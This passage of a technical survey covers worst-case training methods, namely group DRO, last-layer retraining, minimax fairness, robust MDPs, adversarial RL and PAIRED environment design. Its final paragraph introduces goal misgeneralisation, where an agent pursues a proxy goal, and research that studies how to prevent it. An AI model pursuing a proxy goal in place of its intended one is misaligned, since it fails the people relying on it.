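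Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two important limits to the proof. It applies only to linear models and extremely wide networks, which may behave differently from the networks people use. It also assumes that the model is trained until it converges, so it doesn't cover group DRO with early stopping, which often works. However, Zhai and colleagues cite two earlier benchmark studies in which methods of this kind mostly failed to beat ordinary training on real applications, even with early stopping.

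The theory also helps explain why discarding data can work when reweighting doesn't. The model no longer has to fit the discarded examples, so it can reach a different solution. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO but by only 1.5 for discarding. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a type of linear classifier, balancing by discarding lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

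### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that fails on waterbirds on land has failed to learn what waterbirds look like. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested it on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. They repeated the test with a network whose training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The corresponding figures were 38.4% and 94%.

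Both networks could recognise the birds. The problem was mostly that the last layer, which combines the earlier layers' features into a label, gave too much weight to the background. The researchers therefore replaced the last layer with one trained on a small part of the validation set, with equal numbers of examples from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. Group DRO did better on CelebA, with 88.9% against 88.3%, and on MultiNLI, with 77.7% against 74.7%. The last-layer method needs group labels only for the validation set, but it uses them to train the last layer as well as to choose settings.

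This result suggests that a model's worst-group score can rise without the model becoming more broadly competent. On Waterbirds, the score rose by nearly 20 points because the network made better use of features it already had, without learning new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a follow-up study in which features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO. The gain on Waterbirds is still a real improvement for anyone who needs to classify a waterbird on land, but it comes from correcting one decision rule.

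Retraining the last layer doesn't always work. In one artificial dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the type of vehicle with high accuracy from the network's features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method could improve results for the worst group, but the retrained model was still susceptible to misleading cues.

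Retraining can also use the training set itself. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) split it in two, using one part to train the features and the other to train the classifier on top of them. Nguyen reports that this consistently compared well with group DRO.

### Finding the hard examples without group labels

Labelling the misleading cue in every training example is expensive, and these labels often don't exist. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, instead uses a network's own mistakes to find examples from neglected groups. It first trains a network for a limited time and records every training example the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times.

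On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of the network's mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. The second network reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 72.6% on MultiNLI. On average across these and a dataset of online comments, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

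Training on the CVaR of the losses on individual examples, which also needs no groups, did much worse than Just Train Twice, with worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. The examples with the highest losses came from many groups and changed constantly during training. At some points, they included only 20% of the waterbirds on land. Just Train Twice kept its list of examples fixed, and updating the list every ten passes through the data lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%.

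All of these methods still need some group labels. Liu and colleagues needed them in the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train the first network. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a validation set of only 119 images was enough to reach 86.9%, but halving that set reduced accuracy to 76.0%.

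In a more thorough search, Idrissi and colleagues found that Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% over the same four datasets, barely above ordinary training's 73.5%. Every method they tested, including group DRO, lost at least 10 points on average when they chose its settings without group labels.

### Which method leads now

No method leads on all three datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues collected the following worst-group accuracies in 2022, and recent papers still quote many of them. The Spread Spurious Attribute method uses a small labelled set to guess the groups of the remaining examples.

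| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | Training and validation sets | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
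| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

*SAGE* (2026) still reports 92.9% for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA, the best CelebA result in its comparison. It also reports 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which uses no group labels even for validation. That is only about a point below its Waterbirds figure for group DRO, so the advantage of having group labels seems to have shrunk, at least on that dataset.

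Small differences in these rankings mean little. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the original experiments, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments and 89.9% in *SAGE*. That spread is larger than last-layer retraining's lead over group DRO in the table. Results also depend on the version of group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) separately compares against an early-stopped version, which it describes as the most competitive.

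Recent papers often group methods by how many labels they need, which is probably more useful than a single ranking. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does this, and its baselines include group DRO, last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) separately ranks methods that use only validation labels. Group DRO is worth trying when labels are available for the whole training set and the cue is mild, like the one in MultiNLI. When only a small labelled set is available and the visual cue is strong, last-layer retraining takes less compute and works about as well. Work on such simple classifiers continues, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which again uses Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

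Success on these datasets may not carry over to harder problems. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that many methods improved both overall performance and fairness on Waterbirds, but this was harder on datasets with real social disparities. Waterbirds itself becomes much harder when the small groups are removed from training. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), worst-group accuracy for CVaR training fell from 73.1% to 58.0% when the training set had no birds on the unusual background. Group DRO can't fix this, because it can't raise the weight of a group with no examples.

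A high worst-group score can also depend on what each group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the Waterbirds groups the same but changed the mix of species within the minority group. This notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the existing methods it tested. They had learned to handle the species common in that group during training, and the group's average had hidden their poor accuracy on the others.

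## Protecting the worst-off group in fair classification

The waterbirds dataset in the previous section is fixed, but a deployed system's data can change because users it serves badly may leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a company keeps retraining its model on data from the users who remain. One of its examples is a speech recogniser with high average accuracy that often misunderstands minority accents. Speakers with those accents contribute little to the average loss, so training does little to reduce the errors on their speech. Some of them stop using the service, so the next model has less of their speech to learn from and makes more errors on the speakers who stay.

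### How a small imbalance grows

In their model, each group of users changes size from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users this round × share retained + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose a service must give everyone the same number. Half the users want −1 and half want +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose also that equal numbers join each group every round, that the share who stay is e^(−loss), and that the group sizes have settled.

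If chance then brings the first group to 51% of users, the mean moves to −0.02. The first group's loss falls to 0.96 and the second's rises to 1.04, so the service retains 38% of the first group and 35% of the second. The imbalance initially grows by about 10% a round, and the number the service gives everyone keeps moving toward −1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balanced state is unstable in this example. In general, a balanced state is unstable when users react strongly to their losses and serving one group better makes the service much worse for another.

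They also simulated a classifier serving two groups that started at equal size. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. With ordinary training, accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first. After about 300 rounds, on most runs, one group had shrunk and accuracy on it was falling rapidly.

### A worst case without group labels

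Online services often don't know which group each user belongs to, so they can't monitor each group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimised the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. The service only has to choose α, the smallest share of users that a protected group might make up. If the distance is set to (1/α − 1)², measured by the chi-square divergence, the permitted reweightings include one for each group of at least that size that puts all the weight on its members. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss of any such group, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on every such group's loss.

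In practice, the method picks a threshold η and minimises the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

Examples with losses below η contribute nothing, and those with losses above it contribute the square of the excess. With η = 0.95, the value in the simulation, a loss of 1.45 contributes 0.25 and a loss of 1.95 contributes 1. CVaR also uses a threshold but doesn't square the excess. In the simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%, and accuracy was still 75% for a group that made up only 1% of users.

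The researchers then tested text autocompletion with crowdworkers. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. About 1,000 participants each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user groups would change over time. The worst-case method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decrease for the majority. The participants rated working systems, but they didn't write their own tweets, and none of them actually left a service.

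The method can protect the wrong examples, because high losses may come from mislabelled data, from an attacker or from a few unusual members of a group that does well on average. CVaR training had a similar problem on Waterbirds. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities it finds may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

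### Minimax group fairness

When group labels are available in training, a simpler objective is to minimize the largest group error. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) also required the classifier to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available classifier is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They describe a Pareto-efficient classifier as doing no unnecessary harm.

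In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) treat the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses models, and a regulator, who chooses how much each group counts. The regulator first weights each group by its share of the data, then shifts weight towards groups with high errors, as in group DRO. Unlike in group DRO, the learner solves a complete training problem in every round, and the final classifier is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the largest group error within ε of the lowest possible value. For four groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model each time, which is feasible for linear regression but generally not for minimising classification errors. For classification, Diana and colleagues describe their algorithm as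 a principled heuristic.

Martinez and colleagues' algorithm also alternates between training and reweighting. It moves weight towards the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far. Neither algorithm needs to know a person's group when it makes a prediction, which matters in fields like credit and insurance, where using that information can be illegal. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit paper, reports that existing minimax methods have indistinguishable accuracy and differ only in how fast they converge, and that ordinary training is sometimes already minimax optimal, in which case these methods change nothing.

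Martinez and colleagues got their largest gain when predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They used eight groups, defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over patients | 89.5 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Average over groups | 61.9 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
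| Worst group | 19.0 | 66.8 | 72.6 |

Ordinary training worked particularly badly for patients who died. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from detecting more deaths, while also raising more false alarms, rather than from treating ethnic groups more equally. The average over patients fell by 13.3 points because most patients belong to groups for which ordinary training already worked well.

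The gains were much smaller for predicting income, with men and women as the groups. Minimax training of a logistic regression raised accuracy for men, the worse-off group, from 80.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy for women fell from 92.3% to 91.9%. If men's incomes are harder to predict from the available data, no choice of weights can close that gap.

More recent experiments are also fairly favourable to minimax training. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared five training strategies on US employment data, using six measures of unfairness. Minimax training and a method called BADR both did better on every measure than sampling uniformly or fitting a single group. *M²FGB* (2025) applies the minimax objective to gradient boosting, a method that builds a model in stages and is popular for tabular data. It trains on a smooth approximation of the worst group's result, and the exact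 result improved as well.

### Equal errors compared with the smallest maximum

Many fairness methods try to equalise the groups' error rates instead of minimising the largest one. Suppose only three classifiers are available:

| Classifier | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

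Equality selects Q, although Q is much worse than P for group 1 and no better for group 2. Minimax selects R and ranks P and Q equally. Requiring Pareto efficiency rules out Q, and leximin ranks R first, P second and Q last. P has the lowest average error if group 1 contains more than a third of the people.

Diana and colleagues point out that a minimax classifier is never worse for any group than an equal-error classifier from the same set of models. If the equal-error classifier gives every group an error of e, the minimax classifier, which minimizes the highest group error, gives no group an error above e.

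Diana and colleagues compared a minimax classifier, which minimises the highest group error, with one that equalises error across groups. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, and defined groups by race and sex. The minimax classifier's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325, while equalising them gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so even the worst-off group did worse. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show how each objective affects the fit but are weaker evidence of how the classifiers would perform on new defendants.

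The choice of error rate also matters. A classifier that never predicts another arrest has a false positive rate of zero for every group, which is a perfect minimax score, but it misclassifies about 44% of the defendants. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error rate below a chosen cap. When they capped false positive rates at 5%, overall error fell to 39%.

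### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise methods that achieve equality by levelling down, or making the better-off group worse off, when this does not help the worse-off group. Their main example is an imaginary lung cancer screening system that has lower recall for Black patients, meaning that it detects a smaller share of their future cancers. Its developers first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. Recall is then equal, but more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient benefits.

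According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the usual fairness measures encourage developers to equalize groups by making some worse off. Demographic parity, for example, requires only that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate, whether that rate is 0% or 100%. Developers then look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the measure. Changing decisions on uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases, so this classifier usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

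They found this pattern in examples they ran from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Those tests alone could not show whether the better-off group's losses were necessary. In a further experiment on income data, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to the men's level without lowering the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, but it showed that parity didn't require taking positive decisions away from men. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in recall while lowering average recall for every group.

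Studies of online advertising support the same conclusion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to show important ads, such as job ads, to men and women equally. When competition from other advertisers made women much more expensive to reach, the platform's best response was to show men fewer of these ads and women no more than before. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of impressions constant prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement, whose rules do not require constant total impressions. In tests with real ads, the system reduced disparities on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

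Most of this criticism doesn't apply to minimax fairness. Making a better-off group worse off never improves a minimax score, and Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves describe maximin as an alternative that accepts inequalities if they benefit the disadvantaged. But minimax doesn't penalise levelling down either, which is why P and Q tie. Martinez and colleagues' efficiency requirement excludes Q, and so does Diana and colleagues' rule of choosing the tied classifier with the lowest overall error.

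Minimax can still impose losses on a better-off group. Choosing R over P raises group 1's error by 4 points to lower group 2's by 2. Group 2 benefits, so this isn't levelling down, but group 1 might reasonably ask why it should accept a loss twice as large as group 2's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a compromise in which every group must reach a minimum acceptable rate, such as 80% recall. Raising that minimum as far as possible would be the same as maximin, while a lower minimum leaves more room for overall accuracy.

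### Rawls and Harsanyi on the worst-off

The philosophical case for maximin comes mainly from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would allow inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefited the worst-off, because they couldn't reliably estimate their chances of holding each position and a bad outcome could ruin their whole lives. Rawls also argued, as Hashimoto and colleagues summarise him, that such a society would be stable because its minorities would consent to it and try to maintain it. In the loop of departing users, minorities instead leave a system that serves them poorly, although leaving an autocomplete service is much easier than leaving a society.

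John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but drew a different conclusion. He argued that people who don't know their position should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and therefore choose the society with the highest average welfare. This still favours the poor to some extent, since an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Rawls replied that ignorance doesn't justify assuming equal chances, and that people can't be expected to honour an agreement that might leave them in an intolerable position.

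Harsanyi's best-known objection is that maximin sacrifices large gains to avoid small losses. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago, which would mean taking a flight. Maximin requires choosing the New York job because the plane might crash, however small the chance. Rawls answered that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for everyday choices. In a well-ordered society, he thought, large gains for the better-off would normally bring gains for the worst-off too. Harsanyi found it odd that a basic moral principle should fail in small cases and hold in large ones.

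Under Rawls's restriction, the case for maximin is stronger for a system that decides who gets medical care or credit across a whole country than for one that predicts demand for rental bikes, because the first is closer to a basic institution. But Harsanyi's objection can apply to either. Suppose a fourth classifier, S, has group errors of 0.290 and 0.299. Minimax ranks S above P, although S's error is 19 percentage points higher for group 1 and only 0.1 percentage points lower for group 2.

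Diana and colleagues' cap avoids this. With a cap of 0.30 and groups of equal size, P beats S because its overall error is much lower. Another option, closer to Harsanyi's view, is to add up the squares of the group errors, so that reducing a high error counts for more than reducing a low one by the same amount. The totals are 0.098 for R, 0.100 for P and 0.174 for S, so this rule still ranks R above P but ranks S well below both.

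## Training agents against the worst environment

Group DRO and most fair classifiers take their groups from a short list, but an agent faces far more environments, such as every surface a robot might walk on or every layout of walls in a maze. Researchers therefore describe the possible environments with a few adjustable parameters and search for the setting where the agent does worst. But the worst environment is often one where no agent could succeed, and an agent learns nothing by training there. One remedy is to search instead for the environment with the largest regret, which is the gap between how well the agent does and the best that is achievable there.

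### Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

The standard mathematical description of an agent's problem is a Markov decision process, which lists the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities usually come from limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. They and Iyengar (2005) developed a robust version, which replaces the single estimate with a set of possible probabilities and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst probabilities in the set.

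An ordinary planner finds the value of each state by repeating a calculation known as the Bellman update. The value of a state is the best reward available from it now plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust update adds a minimum:

new v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′)]

Here, P(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities considered possible when the agent takes action a in state s, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor.

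Suppose a robot can take a longer route, which is certain to work and worth 70, or cross a wet floor, which is worth 100 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls. If the planner estimates an 80% chance of crossing safely, the ordinary update values the crossing at 80, so the robot crosses. If the data are consistent with any chance from 60% to 90%, the robust update uses 60% and values the crossing at 60, so the robot takes the longer route.

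*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that each round of robust updates reduces the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. The extra minimum need not add much computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) describes the uncertainty in a form for which the robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

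All this depends on an assumption called rectangularity, under which Nature can pick the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. Without such an assumption, the problem is strongly NP-hard even when the set of possible probabilities is convex, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. A weaker version requires independence only between states, but the best policy may then have to choose some actions at random, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes.

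Independence makes the resulting policies cautious because it permits combinations that could never occur. Suppose a drone flies east to deliver a parcel and then returns. Each leg takes 8 minutes with a tailwind and 13 with a headwind. In a steady wind, the round trip takes 21 minutes whether the wind blows east or west. If the wind can be chosen separately for each leg, the worst case is a headwind both ways and a 26-minute trip, so a planner with 25 minutes of battery would cancel a safe flight.

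*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) measured this effect for one policy under a fixed budget of uncertainty. The policy's worst-case return was 35.63 when errors in different states were linked and 31.51 when they were independent.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), builds the set of possible transition probabilities from past observations, so that it contains the true ones with a confidence the planner chooses. Higher confidence requires a larger set, which usually makes the policy more cautious.

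### A second agent that applies forces

A walking robot has too many possible states for a planner to list, and nobody can write down every way a simulator might differ from the real world. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) based *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* on the observation that many such differences act like extra forces. For example, a real floor with more friction than the simulated one exerts an extra force against the motion of the robot's foot. An agent that can cope with well-chosen pushes might therefore also cope with an unfamiliar floor.

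They trained two networks together. The protagonist learns the task, and the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated robot, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between the two networks, improving one while the other is held fixed.

The researchers also set the maximum force the adversary can apply. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary training. As the limit rises, the protagonist trains on worse outcomes, much as in CVaR with a smaller fraction. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always make the protagonist fail.

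Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. The table gives the average total reward of the best policy when no adversary is present.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Adversarial training improved performance by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and reduced it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Worst-case training normally lowers performance in ordinary conditions, so this result is better than expected. The average over all 50 policies was also higher on the four harder tasks. Ordinary training often fails on tasks like these, so part of the gain may come from more reliable training.

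The more relevant test changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed fixed during training. The adversarially trained policies got higher rewards for most combinations of the two. They had become robust to changes that were absent from their training, although the robot still had to do the same task with the same body.

On the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the adversary learned a fairly subtle tactic. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, which forced the protagonist to speed up and risk leaving the track. The protagonist could have countered a push in the opposite direction by slowing down.

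Later work found weaknesses in the method. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), policies trained with one adversary were fairly robust to random noise in their actions, but policies trained with a group of adversaries were more robust to new adversaries trained to defeat the finished policy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable.

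### Environments that no agent can solve

Training can fail when the adversary is too strong. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained the simulated hopper against an adversary that applied twisting forces to its joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary could make the task impossible. The hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

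The problem is worse when the adversary designs the whole environment. Dennis and colleagues call this setting unsupervised environment design. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the mazes, or levels, for training. An adversary that only minimizes the agent's return can wall off the goal.

Suppose there are two mazes, one open and one blocked, and the best possible return in the open maze is 0.9.

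| Policy | Return, open maze | Return, blocked maze | Lowest return | Regret, open maze | Regret, blocked maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the goal quickly | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds it slowly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Never finds it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Every policy has a lowest return of 0, so the worst-case objective ranks them all equally. The adversary can also keep the learner from ever seeing the open maze by presenting the blocked one every time. Regret in the blocked maze is always 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret presents the open maze until the learner can solve it quickly.

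Maximizing the average score can also select the wrong policy. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 in each of five equally likely environments. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four, so they average 80. Maximizing the average therefore selects one of these five. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

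Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap in reward between the two is wider than the spread of rewards within either. If some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then any minimax-regret policy does too.

### The three agents of PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues' method, called PAIRED, estimates the best possible return in each environment with a second learner, the antagonist, which plays the same levels as the protagonist. A third network, the adversary, designs the levels. Each round of training works as follows:

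1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid with 169 free squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

In a blocked maze, both learners and the adversary earn 0. The adversary earns a reward only by finding a maze that the antagonist can solve better than the protagonist can.

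The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an antagonist earns 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.55 in one that takes it 125. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary does better with the shorter one. It therefore tends to build the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one, so the protagonist gets a curriculum of increasingly hard mazes without anyone designing it.

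Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if it plays its best response to the adversary and antagonist, and they together play their best response to it. But they note that training several agents at once may not converge. They also found that regret was a noisy reward for the protagonist and antagonist, and that training both on the ordinary maze reward worked better for learning complex behaviour. The transfer results below, however, come from agents trained on regret.

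The adversary still needs to find some solvable mazes at the start. In an alternative design, it went through the grid and chose what to put in each square. The agents then learned to solve only much shorter mazes, with an average solved path of about 2 steps instead of about 15. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary was more likely to produce impossible mazes with this design, which left both agents with nothing to learn from and the adversary with no regret to increase.

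### Transfer to unseen mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a plain minimax adversary and with domain randomisation, which places the agent, goal and walls at random. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable mazes as training went on. They then tested the agents, without further training, on human-designed mazes. The table gives the share of successful attempts on the two hardest mazes, from five training runs with ten attempts each.

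| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED also had a large advantage in a layout of 16 rooms. All three methods did well on simpler layouts, although the minimax agent was significantly worse in a maze with 50 blocks. In the hopper experiment, PAIRED kept the task solvable without limiting the adversary, and its policies performed better with new masses and friction.

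This is better evidence of breadth than Agent57's 57 scores, because a single network had to play every maze, including mazes it had never seen. But the breadth is limited to new layouts of one task. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch of the grid, and Dennis and colleagues note that PAIRED's training levels look similar to a labyrinth through such a small window. They also used a different labyrinth and a different maze to choose the training settings, so the settings had already been tuned on mazes similar to the test mazes. Even the best method failed on 60% of its attempts at one maze and 82% at the other.

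### When the largest regret can't fall any further

Minimax regret also has a weakness, because some regret is unavoidable when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose a room has two identical doors, with a prize worth 1 behind one of them, and a wrong choice ends the episode. Someone who knew where the prize was would earn 1, but an agent that doesn't know can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 wherever the prize is. Suppose the same agent has a regret of 0.3 in an ordinary maze, which it could reduce to 0 with practice. An adversary that seeks the largest regret will keep presenting the doors, where the agent has nothing left to learn, so the agent will never practice the maze.

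*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem and showed in experiments that it makes learning stop early. The problem is another example of the ties that a pure worst-case objective allows. The paper proposes a stricter objective that selects a subset of the minimax-regret policies and requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels too. Its algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

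### Estimating what an agent can still learn

Most later methods drop PAIRED's antagonist and estimate regret from the learner's own experience. One common estimate is the highest return the learner has achieved on a level minus its current return. If the learner has never done well on a level, this estimate is low even when there is a lot of room for improvement.

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues argued that these methods performed poorly because of such estimates. They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that solves the level with probability p. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. This excludes impossible levels without anyone having to identify them, but it also excludes levels that are only too hard for now. The method samples a large batch of random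 levels, scores them, and trains on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and random ones.

The researchers tested this on JaxNav, a simulated navigation task, and used CVaR to measure each agent's success rate on its worst levels. All the methods had similar average success across all levels, but learnability sampling did best on the worst levels over a wide range of CVaR fractions, even though it doesn't seek out those levels during training.

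One regret-based method did match it, scoring levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and sampling only levels known to be solvable, so that its scores were close to true regret. When Rutherford and colleagues let it sample unsolvable levels too, it did badly because it sampled them disproportionately often. Their results are evidence against the usual estimates of regret, but not against using regret itself to choose levels.

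Learnability has since become a common choice. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it because regret cannot feasibly be computed exactly in complex environments. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for AI systems, builds its environment-design tasks on Rutherford and colleagues' method but describes regret as having the better theoretical basis.

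### Minimax regret and the wrong goal

An agent can also transfer its skills to a new environment but use them for the wrong purpose. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner, and keep going there when the cheese is somewhere else. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training on regret prevents this problem.

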